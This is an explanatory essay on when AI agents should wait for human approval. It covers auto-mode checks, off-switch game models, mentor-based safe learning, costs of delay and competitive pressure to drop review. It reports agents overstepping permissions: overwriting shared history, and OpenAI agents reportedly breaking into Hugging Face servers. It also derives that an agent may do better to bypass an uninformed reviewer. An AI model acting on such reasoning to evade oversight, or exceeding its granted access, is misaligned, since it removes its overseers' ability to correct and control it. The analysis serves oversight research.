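The best argument for a human reviewer is that a person can supply facts that no check has. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that auto mode let through, it found that the check had usually detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes, and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history. Asking her may be the only reliable way to find out whether she meant to allow that. Anthropic tried rewriting the check's instructions, but every attempt did more harm than good.

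A person can also have authority that a check lacks. Turan asked a language model to play three reviewers and label the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Even perfect accuracy would not settle that disagreement, because it is about how much risk to accept. Someone responsible for the storage budget and the data can accept a 5 percent chance of losing a volume, and her approval then changes what the agent is permitted to do.

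In one case Green mentions, staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a risk-scoring tool, presumably because they knew things about the families that the score left out. Experienced users of Claude Code may also be drawing on what they know. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval*, they turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often, which moves them from being in the loop to being on the loop.

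Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Auto mode also returns decisions to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Asking the right person doesn't guarantee a good answer. In another part of Yan's experiment, a model decided which actions needed approval. It flagged all seven unrequested actions, and the participants then approved 46 percent of them. Some of these approvals were reasonable, since a person may welcome a call to confirm her flight even if she didn't ask for it. Others went against the participants' own wishes. A third group had set standing rules for the assistant, most of which told it to ask first. These participants received 56 prompts about unrequested actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24.

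The storage agent should ask the volume's owner, who is often not the engineer running the agent. The prompt "Delete vol-0837?" makes little use of what the owner knows. If the prompt also includes the agent's reason, that it found no activity for 30 days, the owner can reply that the annual audit reads the volume every December.

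## Does a pause help when the reviewer has never seen such a case?

The owner can object to deleting a volume because she has seen it used in the annual audit. Nobody has such knowledge when a capable system proposes something truly new. Suppose the storage agent has invented a way to compress files. It asks to use it on the company's archive and then delete the originals, which have no backup. The engineers can't understand the method, and no company has ever used anything like it.

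As before, the deletion has a 95 percent chance of saving $100 and a 5 percent chance of costing $1,000.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a machine should let a person stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth *U* to the human, and switching off is worth zero. The robot tries to get the human as much value as possible, but it is uncertain what *U* is.

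A rational human who knows *U* allows the action only if *U* is positive, so waiting for her is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E stands for the average over all the possibilities. Without her, the robot can only choose whichever of acting and switching off is better on average, which is worth max(E[*U*], 0). The gain from deferring to her is therefore

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

For the archive, this gain is 95 − 45 = $50, the same as the quasi-option value. The gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the action might turn out either good or bad. The robot then has no reason to disable its off switch, even if it is highly confident in its plan, because the human will stop it only when stopping is better for her.

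Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/*β*)), where a larger *β* makes her choices more random. If *β* is $100, she refuses 27 percent of harmless deletions but approves only about 1 in 22,000 harmful ones, and deferring to her still gains about $24. This result assumes that she judges best when the most is at stake. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands, and an engineer who can't follow a compression method is no more likely to notice a fatal flaw than a trivial one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

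Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car. The car might develop a fault, but the toddler could not recognise it.

### A reviewer who approves at random

An engineer who doesn't understand the compression method is in the toddler's position. Suppose she approves with probability *p*, whatever the value of *U*. (An earlier section used *p* for the length of a pause.) The company can then expect

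*p* × 45 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 45*p*,

which is less than the $45 from acting at once unless she approves everything. Her refusals are like lightning, which can also switch off a robot but carries no information about whether the robot was doing any good. By this reasoning, even an agent that wants only what is best for the company does better to bypass her.

A delay can be useful even when the reviewer is uninformed. Suppose events during the wait stop 30 percent of harmful deletions and no harmless ones. The table leaves out the downsides of the delay.

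| Arrangement | Expected value | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer who knows *U* | $95.00 | $50.00 |
| Reviewer who approves 97% at random | $43.65 | −$1.35 |
| Reviewer who approves half at random | $22.50 | −$22.50 |
| Timed delay with no reviewer | $60.00 | $15.00 |
| Timed delay, then a reviewer who approves 97% at random | $58.20 | $13.20 |

The delay is worth having, but the reviewer reduces its value by $1.80. The company would do better with a timer and someone who can respond to warnings. That person doesn't need to understand the agent's method, because a new kind of action can cause a familiar kind of harm. An engineer who can't follow the compression code can still see that an old invoice comes back garbled if she tries to open one before the agent deletes the originals.

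All these figures depend on the 5 percent chance of harm, which is hard to trust for a new invention. The estimate may come from the agent itself, and the engineer can't check it if she can't judge the method. If the true chance is 20 percent, deleting the originals at once loses $120 on average. A reviewer who decides by coin toss halves that loss, and one who refuses everything unfamiliar avoids it. Random review is therefore worse than no review only if the action is worth taking on average.

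### When each side knows something the other does not

In practice, the human and the machine usually each know something relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has obtained some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

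| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and to approve on version 2.0, where the average is +2. The overall average payoff is then 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. Legacy code fails on the wrong system, while modern code can crash the computer. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore skips some reviews, even though the user is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her goals.

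If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, she would choose correctly every time, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone without loss. Partial measures have less predictable effects. Giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best policy defer to her less often.

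They also prove that a machine need never defer if it knows everything the human knows. The compression agent may be close to that position. But the proof assumes that the machine shares the human's goals and that asking her has no downside. A company that can't verify that the goals match has a good reason to keep its approval gate. The result about communication also assumes that the human draws every correct conclusion from what she receives, but the agent can send the engineer its entire source code and she may still have no idea whether the method works.

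A system could instead learn from experience when to ask. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps. An AI repeatedly chooses between acting alone and deferring to a human, and it learns from its rewards to defer when the risk is high. This should work best for risks that resemble earlier ones, because past rewards provide the least information about the first action of its kind.

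### Traps

Experience is an even poorer guide when the first mistake is final. Learning theorists call a state from which no recovery is possible a "trap". *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner must choose between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with nothing to distinguish them in advance. The learner can find out which is which only by trying one, and if it chooses wrong, it can no longer use what it has learned.

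Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees work by trying every action. Their proofs assume that the learner can recover from any error, or that someone periodically returns it to the start. Other proofs measure only how well the learner does from whatever state it has reached. By that standard, a learner that has made a disastrous mistake it can't undo still counts as a success if all its remaining actions are equally bad, because it can't choose wrongly among them.

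### What a learner can gain by asking for help

A learner can avoid traps without trying them if it can ask someone who knows better, called a mentor in these papers. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent that plans for the worst. It keeps enough of the most probable models of how the world might work to cover, say, 95 percent of its belief, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if the mentor seems likely to do much better than that plan, or if every plan might earn nothing.

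Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. If it is pessimistic enough, it will also probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even one that its designers could not describe.

The proof uses a false model of the world that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, then predicts that all rewards stop forever. Until the event happens, both models fit the evidence equally well, so no observation can rule out the false one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore continues to consider the false model and treats causing the event as worthless. If the agent initially gave the false model a probability of *w* and ignores a share *e* of its belief when it plans, the chance that it causes the event is at most *e*/*w*. If *w* is 1 percent, the agent has to plan for 99.99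 percent of its belief to lower that limit to 1 percent.

This guarantee requires only that the mentor avoid causing the disaster herself when the agent hands her the choice. She doesn't have to recognise a dangerous plan. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to see that a series of actions leads to disaster and still never carry it out by accident, because it is too complicated.

An approval gate is harder for the engineer because she has to judge the machine's plan. She can only guess whether the agent's compression method is sound. But if the agent asks what she would do with the archive, she can answer that she would use an ordinary compression program and check the results before deleting anything. That answer is safe even though she knows nothing about the agent's method.

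The design has two serious drawbacks. The agent avoids harmless novelties as well as harmful ones, so it might never use a better compression method. The calculations are feasible only if the agent considers a very simple set of models, but the proof requires that set to include the true model.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines how often a learner needs to ask a mentor for help. Its first result is that, in the worst case, a learner that asks about only a vanishing share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. This is because there may be a great many kinds of situation, and advice about one may be no help in the next. The learner has to guess in most of them, and the small risks add up. If each guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in catastrophe,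 the chance of making 5,000 guesses without one is less than 1 percent.

If the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones, the learner can imitate the mentor in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. Over time, its risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of decisions on which it asks approaches zero.

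Learning can take an extremely long time. The proven limit on the learner's extra risk shrinks roughly as *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 1)), where *T* is the number of decisions and *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature, cutting the limit to a tenth takes about 1,000 times as many decisions. With ten features, it takes about 10²¹ times as many. A real learner may do much better than this worst-case limit, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

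The guarantee also compares the learner only with its mentor. If the mentor will eventually cause a catastrophe, a learner that matches her will too. The 2024 paper therefore recommends a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggests that people should perhaps avoid applications where no such mentor exists. The 2025 paper extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning high reward, but still measures success against the mentor. It also describes a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the learner can surpass its mentor. That result requires a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. It also requires finitely many situations and finitely many hypotheses about the world.

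None of these results requires the mentor to know the best action, but they protect the learner only if the mentor has a safe action to recommend. A mentor overseeing an archive can recommend keeping the originals. But a surgeon who has never seen the patient's condition may have no safe action to recommend halfway through an operation, when stopping may be as dangerous as continuing.

### Information that comes only from acting

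An engineer who always keeps the originals will never find out whether the new method works. Economists raised a similar objection to the theory of quasi-option value. Freeman (1984), in *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, and Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, pointed out that people can sometimes learn the effects of a development only by starting it, in which case the prospect of learning is a reason to act.

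Fisher and Hanemann accepted the logic. Their example is oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is. But they thought such cases were unusual in decisions about wild land, where the main uncertainty is usually what the development would destroy. Biologists can study whether the plants on a tract have medical uses without anyone building on it. Fisher and Hanemann also asked how much development it takes to get the information. Freeman had assumed that any amount reveals everything, in which case a very small development is enough. In the published version of their reply, they concluded that the case for a positive quasi-option value was "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning.

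Their two questions also apply to AI actions. Can anyone get the information without taking the irreversible step? If not, how small a step is enough to get it?

#### Small, reversible trials

Suppose the agent first deletes the originals of only 1 percent of the archive, and that any flaw in its method would show up there. A flaw would then cost about $10 instead of $1,000. If the company goes on to the full deletion only after a successful trial, it can expect

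0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 10 = $94.50.

That is only 50 cents less than it would get with a reviewer who knew the answer in advance. A trial on copies would be better still. Without anyone needing to understand the method, the company could compress the files, restore them and compare the results with the originals before deleting anything.

A successful trial is only limited evidence that a method is safe. If the agent restores 1,000 randomly chosen files without an error, the company can be 95 percent confident that the method fails on less than about 0.3 percent of files. In an archive of a million files, nearly 3,000 could still be lost. A trial also can't reveal harm that appears only years later or only at full scale. If the agent can tell a trial from the real thing, its good behaviour in the trial is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

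Some actions can't be tested safely on a small scale, because even the first trial may cause irreversible harm. An agent that publishes one copy of a secret document has made it public, and releasing a single organism that can reproduce may have the same result as releasing a thousand.

#### Simulation

A simulation serves the same purpose as first running a command in an isolated container. It works well for file compression, because a copy of a file is identical to the original. It works less well for a new drug or trading strategy, because the simulated patient or market contains only what its designers knew to put in. An action that no human has experience with is likely to depend on something the designers left out.

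Plaut and colleagues make a similar point about training an AI entirely in a laboratory, where every error is recoverable. They argue that a sufficiently general system will inevitably meet new situations once people start using it, and that machine learning models often behave unpredictably in such situations.

#### Outside expertise

A pause can also give the company time to find a reviewer who knows more, which is useful even if the first reviewer knows nothing. Suppose a specialist in compression would catch 40 percent of harmful deletions and wrongly refuse 5 percent of harmless ones. Her review would gain the company 50 × 0.4 − 95 × 0.05 = $15.25 per proposal, so consulting her would be worthwhile if her fee and the delay together cost less than that. Similarly, the toddler's car could stop somewhere safe and call an adult.

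But experts also learn from experience, and by assumption nobody has experience of this action. The specialist may be able to judge familiar parts of the method, such as how it stores its index, but not the whole. Experts with the same training may also miss the same flaw, so their agreement can be less reassuring than it looks.

If the company can't run a safe trial, build a realistic simulation or find anyone who understands the action, it has little to gain by waiting and then approving. It must either accept the agent's own estimate of the risk or refuse the action. Refusing to delete the archive costs the company at most $100 in savings, so a mistaken refusal would do little harm.

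## What does delay cost, and when is waiting the more dangerous choice?

Keeping an archive while people decide does little harm because nothing happens to the files in the meantime. Delay is more serious when requests arrive faster than reviewers can clear them, or when the harm a person is trying to prevent grows while she thinks.

### Queues, staff and output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the shared code. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

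The company coped mainly by having people review a smaller share of the changes. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Even so, changes labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to approval and merging than comparable changes by the same author.

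Engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. This is only weak evidence that the lost review was useless, because counting reversals misses defects that nobody noticed or that people fixed in another way. The evidence also comes from one company, which can usually undo a bad code change. The figures show how the burden of review grows with volume, but they can't be used to judge its value before an irreversible action.

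In a simple model of queues, doubling a reviewer's load can far more than double the wait. If a reviewer can handle ten requests an hour on average and *n* arrive at random each hour, the average time from request to answer is 1/(10 − *n*) hours. At 4.5 requests an hour, this is about 11 minutes. At 9 requests an hour, it is a full hour. The wait is therefore longest when the reviewer is busiest, and that may be unrelated to how dangerous the action is.

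The gain from removing approvals is harder to measure. Anthropic reports that, at business customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it ship about 25 percent more pull requests. But Anthropic describes no controlled comparison, and people who turn on automatic approval may already have been more productive. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI tools were far more productive than other developers even before they adopted the tools.

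McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75 percent of the variable running costs of an AI customer service agent in banking. The article gives no sample or method for the figure, which excludes fixed costs such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

Oversight can make up a large share of an agent's cost without making the agent unprofitable. In McKinsey's illustrative example of opening a bank account, the total cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to $10–30, even with two to four teams of people providing oversight. Oversight's share would also rise if computing became cheaper. If oversight costs $75 and computing $25, halving the price of computing raises oversight from 75 to 86 percent of the total, even though it still costs $75.

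### Harm that grows during the wait

Human review takes time and money, and a company can compare both directly with the losses that review prevents. The comparison changes when the system has no safe state to wait in, because harm builds up during the wait.

Suppose an intruder is copying customers' files from the storage volume, and deleting the volume is the only way to stop the copying. There is still a 5 percent chance that a team needs the volume. As before, a warning takes two hours to arrive on average and each hour of waiting costs $5. The leak adds a loss that doubles every half hour, as the intruder finds more valuable files. After *t* hours it comes to

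*A*(2^(2*t*) − 1),

where *A* is the loss in the first half hour. The table shows the net gain from waiting, compared with deleting the volume at once.

| Length of wait | No leak | Slow leak (*A* = $2) | Fast leak (*A* = $20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $9 | $7 | −$11 |
| 1 hour | $15 | $9 | −$45 |
| 2 hours | $22 | −$8 | −$278 |
| 3.2 hours | $24 | −$143 | −$1,645 |

With the slow leak, the best wait falls from 3.2 hours to about an hour, and waiting 3.2 hours is much worse than not waiting. With the fast leak, even the first minute of waiting loses money. The speed of the warnings and the chance that a team needs the volume are the same in all three columns.

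### Cars and missiles

Automatic emergency braking allows a direct comparison between warning a driver and braking without waiting for her. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 21 metres in the second and a half that a driver may need to react, and about 12 more while braking hard. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, compared crash records of cars with and without these systems. A warning alone was associated with 27 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes, and a warning combined with automatic braking was associated with 50 percent fewer.

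Braking by mistake can also cause a crash if another car is following closely. But it usually only startles people briefly, so designers can accept some unnecessary braking to avoid braking too late, like Wiener's driver, who brakes after he has hit the wall.

In missile defence, firing on a false alarm can kill people, but so can waiting. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship carried a gun that could detect and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, but the crew had left it in standby mode and it never fired. A missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in less than a minute and a half, which may leave no time to ask for permission to fire.

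In March 2003, the crew of an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border made the opposite mistake. The system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. A British inquiry found that the crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet because its flight path was changing.

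Both crews faced a possible missile, so the kind of weapon isn't enough to decide whether to wait. The decision also depended on how likely the threat was to be real and what the crew could learn in a few more seconds. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions over Iraq in 2003, so even a rare misclassification had many chances to occur.

### Intruders in a network

Defenders of computer networks often say that they can no longer wait for human approval. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from their first foothold to other parts of a victim's network. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes. If an engineer took forty minutes to approve isolating an infected machine, the approval would often come too late.

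Waiting can also make the damage from an intrusion irreversible. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of investigations by Google's security company Mandiant, describes ransomware groups that delete a victim's backups as well as encrypting its data (Kutscher, 2026). A company that waits an hour to respond may lose the backups it needs to restore its systems.

Some attackers break in and then hand their access to a second group. According to Kutscher's summary, the median time between the two steps fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That drop is easy to misread because, as Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports, this pattern appeared in only 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The time shrank largely because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

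Many intrusions are slow. The median time attackers spent inside a network before detection rose from 11 to 14 days, and for espionage it was 122 days. Removing a ten-minute approval step will hardly help if the alarm comes after 122 days. Both vendors also sell security services, so they benefit when customers feel hurried, although the long detection times suggest that Kutscher is not reporting only the alarmingly fast cases.

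Software updates pose a similar problem. CrowdStrike (2026) describes attackers linked to China who exploited critical flaws within 24 hours after someone published a demonstration of the exploit. A committee that approves updates once a week would leave systems exposed for days. Faster approval would not help with flaws that attackers exploit before a repair exists, and CrowdStrike's own faulty update in 2024 shows that a hurried repair can do damage too.

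A mistaken defence does damage of its own, which is a reason to hesitate. In CRN's *Automating More Security Decisions Key To Keeping Up With AI Attacks*, one security executive said that staff who take down the chief executive's email worry about losing their jobs. Suppose that isolating a healthy server costs $2,000 in lost business, and that leaving an infected one connected during a half-hour review costs $98,000. Isolating the server at once is then better if the chance of infection is above 2 percent. If only one alert in a thousand is real, review is much cheaper on average, so a company can't decide from the attackers' speed alone.

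Official advice recognises the need for both speed and human oversight. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said some attack activities that once took weeks can now take minutes, and that it plans a national defence that uses AI agents. The centre also helped write NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, which calls human oversight essential. These positions are compatible if agents contain an attack at once and people decide what to do next.

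### When doing nothing is irreversible

Waiting for approval can cause irreversible harm. Suppose the storage provider will erase the volume at midnight unless the company pays $20 to renew it. If the agent asks for permission to pay and nobody replies, the data are gone. If losing the data has a 5 percent chance of costing the company $1,000, the expected loss from not paying is $50, so it's better to renew at once. Quasi-option value belongs to whichever choice people can still change later, which isn't always doing nothing.

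In climate policy, acting and waiting are both partly irreversible, a problem the economist Charles Kolstad analysed in two 1996 papers. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so a government that waits to cut emissions can't easily undo the result. But a government that acts now may spend money on equipment and be unable to recover it if warming turns out to do little damage. The prospect of learning more is a reason to emit less because of the first risk and to invest less because of the second.

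Kolstad showed that the first reason affects today's choice only if a government might one day want to emit less than nothing. A government that later finds it has emitted too much can often correct the mistake by emitting less from then on. In his numerical model, the equipment mattered more, so expecting to learn favoured somewhat weaker controls at first. That result depends on how bad he assumed the damage could be. If warming could pass a threshold beyond which later cuts came too late, waiting would be more dangerous.

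The debate over drug approval concerns people who die while a useful drug is under review. In the 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that the United States suffered from a "drug lag". He estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. But practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. Other drugs of the same type did save lives after heart attacks, so people did die because of the lag, even though practolol was a poor example.

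Defenders of slow approval point to thalidomide. Its American distributor applied for FDA approval in September 1960, and the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence of safety. Her early concerns included nerve damage. In November 1961, the drug's German maker withdrew it after doctors linked it to severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 children worldwide. Kelsey's judgement created a delay, during which much stronger evidence arrived. But that evidence came from countries where the drug was already in use, so waiting would have produced no new evidence if every country had held the drug back without testing it further.

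In 2008, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues tried to weigh the harm from delaying drugs against the harm from approving unsafe ones. They estimated that faster access under the 1992 law that set deadlines for the FDA brought benefits equivalent to 140,000–310,000 years of life, while drugs that manufacturers later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. These figures favour speed, but the first is an economic gain converted into years of life, not a count of survivors. They also reflect a change from slow to faster review, so they don't show that the FDA should stop reviewing drugs.

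Officials may give too little weight to the harm from delay. A patient injured by a bad drug can name the person who approved it, but the family of someone who died waiting may never learn that the drug existed. An engineer reviewing an AI's actions can face similar incentives, since a colleague will ask who approved deleting a database but may not notice who left an urgent repair unapproved overnight.

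### A halt that people race to beat

A delay can also bring on the event it is meant to prevent. At the start of 2016, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker, which stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies moved 5 percent, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7 percent.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5 percent soon after 1 p.m. After trading resumed, its loss reached 7 percent in about seven minutes. On 7 January, it fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of the opening, and its loss reached 7 percent about two minutes after the pause. Trading that day lasted less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, and its spokesman acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so push prices towards the level that triggers it.

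The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described this possibility in 1994. Suppose a shareholder would lose 1 percent of her money by selling now instead of waiting for a better price, and 5 percent if she waited and a halt kept her from selling. Selling now is the better choice if the chance of a halt is above 20 percent. Her sale lowers the price, which makes a halt more likely and gives the next shareholder a stronger reason to sell. In China, the two thresholds were so close that once trading resumed after the first pause, investors had good reason to expect the second.

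The speed of the falls after each pause fits this explanation, but the market also had other reasons to fall. A survey published on 4 January showed weak Chinese manufacturing, and investors feared that large shareholders would soon be free to sell. By the end of the month, the index had fallen roughly another tenth with no circuit breaker in place. The rule may have sped up a fall that would have happened anyway.

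American markets offer evidence against a general magnet effect. In March 2020, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 triggered a 15-minute halt on four days, and the index did not reach the next threshold, 13 percent, on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found no significant rush to sell before the halts. The wider gap between thresholds may have helped, since a trader who sat through the first pause was less likely to face another. Traders had even less to fear from the five-second pause in the flash crash, because it could not stop them from trading for long.

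Announcing that every deletion will need a day's review from Monday would create a comparable risk for the storage team. Engineers might delete everything they can on Friday, with less care than usual.

### Telling the cases apart

The earlier rule for the storage volume, that waiting is worthwhile only if 50*r* is greater than the hourly cost *k*, can serve as a general test. Replace the $50 with *L*, the expected loss from a mistaken action, and *k* with *g*, the harm and other costs that each hour of waiting adds. With *r* still the rate of useful warnings, a wait gains something at the outset only if

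*L* × *r* > *g*.

The ordinary storage volume passes easily, at $25 an hour against a *g* of $5. With the fast leak, *g* starts at about $33, so the volume fails. A driver about to hit a wall may learn a little in the next second, but the harm grows far faster. The Patriot crew's choice was closer, since a few more seconds could have corrected the classification, but a real missile would have kept approaching during that time. If a delay makes people rush, *g* has to include the damage they do by rushing.

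The test works badly when information arrives all at once, such as when the payroll job runs at noon. The company then has to compare the total loss from waiting until noon with the loss that the information could prevent. People can also exaggerate *g* to avoid review. For example, a company may lose customers to a faster rival, but that doesn't make a mistaken deletion any easier to undo.

Defenders of delay can fairly reply that in many emergencies, the urgent action is a way to gain time. Automatic braking stops the car, isolating an infected server stops the intruder, and halting trades stops a program like Knight Capital's from losing more money. In each case, a machine quickly makes the situation safe, and a person can decide the rest later. Similarly, the storage company doesn't have to delete its leaking volume if the agent can disconnect it from the network. Disconnecting it stops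 the copying within seconds and gives the engineers all afternoon to find out who needs the files.

This reply doesn't cover every case. Nobody can undo the launch of an interceptor that hits a friendly aircraft, and a dying patient can't safely wait for a drug's approval.

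## Why does competition shorten or remove these delays?

A company may drop human review even when waiting is safe and worthwhile, because a rival that doesn't wait can finish the same work sooner.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms sell agents that clean up cloud storage, and each must decide whether its agent waits for a person's approval before deleting anything. A firm that skips review works faster and takes customers from a firm that keeps it, but the faster firm's agent also destroys more data, and the firm pays for some of the damage. The table shows invented annual profits in millions of dollars, with the first firm's profit listed first.

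| | Second firm keeps review | Second firm drops review |
|---|---|---|
| First firm keeps review | 10, 10 | 4, 11 |
| First firm drops review | 11, 4 | 7, 7 |

Dropping review is a dominant strategy for the first firm, meaning that it earns more by doing so whatever the second firm does. It earns 11 instead of 10 if the second firm keeps review, and 7 instead of 4 if the second firm drops it. The second firm faces the same figures, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms drop review and earn 7 each, although they would earn 10 each if both kept it.

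A penalty for dropping review can change the result. If the rival keeps review, a penalty above $1 million is enough, because dropping review then earns less than the $10 million from keeping it. If the rival has dropped review, the penalty must exceed $3 million to push the profit from dropping it below the $4 million from keeping it. A penalty above $3 million therefore makes keeping review more profitable whatever the rival does. With a penalty between $1 million and $3 million, each firm does best to copy the other, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If a regulator catches one offender in ten, the fine must exceed $30 million for the expected penalty to exceed $3 million.

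Two firms that compete year after year may not need a regulator to make them keep human review. Suppose each keeps review until the other drops it, then drops it for good. The firm that drops review first gains 1 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. It does better to keep review if it values each year's profit more than a quarter as much as the previous year's. But this works only if each firm can see whether the other's agent waits for review, and a newcomer with no profits to protect could still disrupt the arrangement.

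The model leaves out liability, reputation and customers willing to pay for review. Lawsuits and lost trust work like the penalty, so they would remove the dilemma if they cost a firm that drops review more than another $3 million a year. If customers would pay an extra $4 million to the only firm that offers review, that firm would earn $8 million, compared with $7 million if it dropped review. But if both firms offered review, either could still raise its profit from $10 million to $11 million by dropping it. The market would then tend to split, with one firm offering review and the other going without it to move faster.

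The table also includes only the firms' own profits. Outsiders may bear the damage, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Two firms without review might then earn 12 each, and they would have no reason to agree on restraint unless they faced a penalty or a claim for damages from outside.

### Users who turn off the prompts

Users often remove the delay before any vendor does. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Only 5 percent had allowed every command, but another 43 percent had approved a program such as Python in advance, which is nearly as permissive because an agent can do almost anything through a Python script. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive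 sessions began in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". One person had given the agent standing permission to start a second copy of itself with no restrictions.

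These figures are weak evidence of competition, since an engineer may turn off the prompts because they annoy her. Competition adds pressure to turn them off when her employer measures output, as in the software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. The figures also support a change that Anthropic was announcing at the time. Still, they show that a company can infer little about delays from having an approval gate in its software if a quarter of sessions skip it.

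### Vendors that changed the default

Vendors then began to replace approval prompts with automated checks. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) still called approval of every file change and shell command "a safe default" and offered the automated check as an option. Less than five months later, Anthropic made the check the default.

| Date in 2026 | Vendor | Change |
|---|---|---|
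| 24 March | Anthropic | Offers auto mode as an option on one plan |
| April | OpenAI | Adds Auto-review, an option that sends approval requests to a second AI agent |
| 22 May | Cursor | Withdraws the "Ask Every Time" setting for new users |
| 29 May | Cursor | Makes its own automated review the recommended default |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Lets users turn on automated review with a single command-line option |
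| 14 August | Anthropic | Makes auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans for individuals and teams |
| 22 October | Anthropic | Announces the same default for most of its Claude apps |

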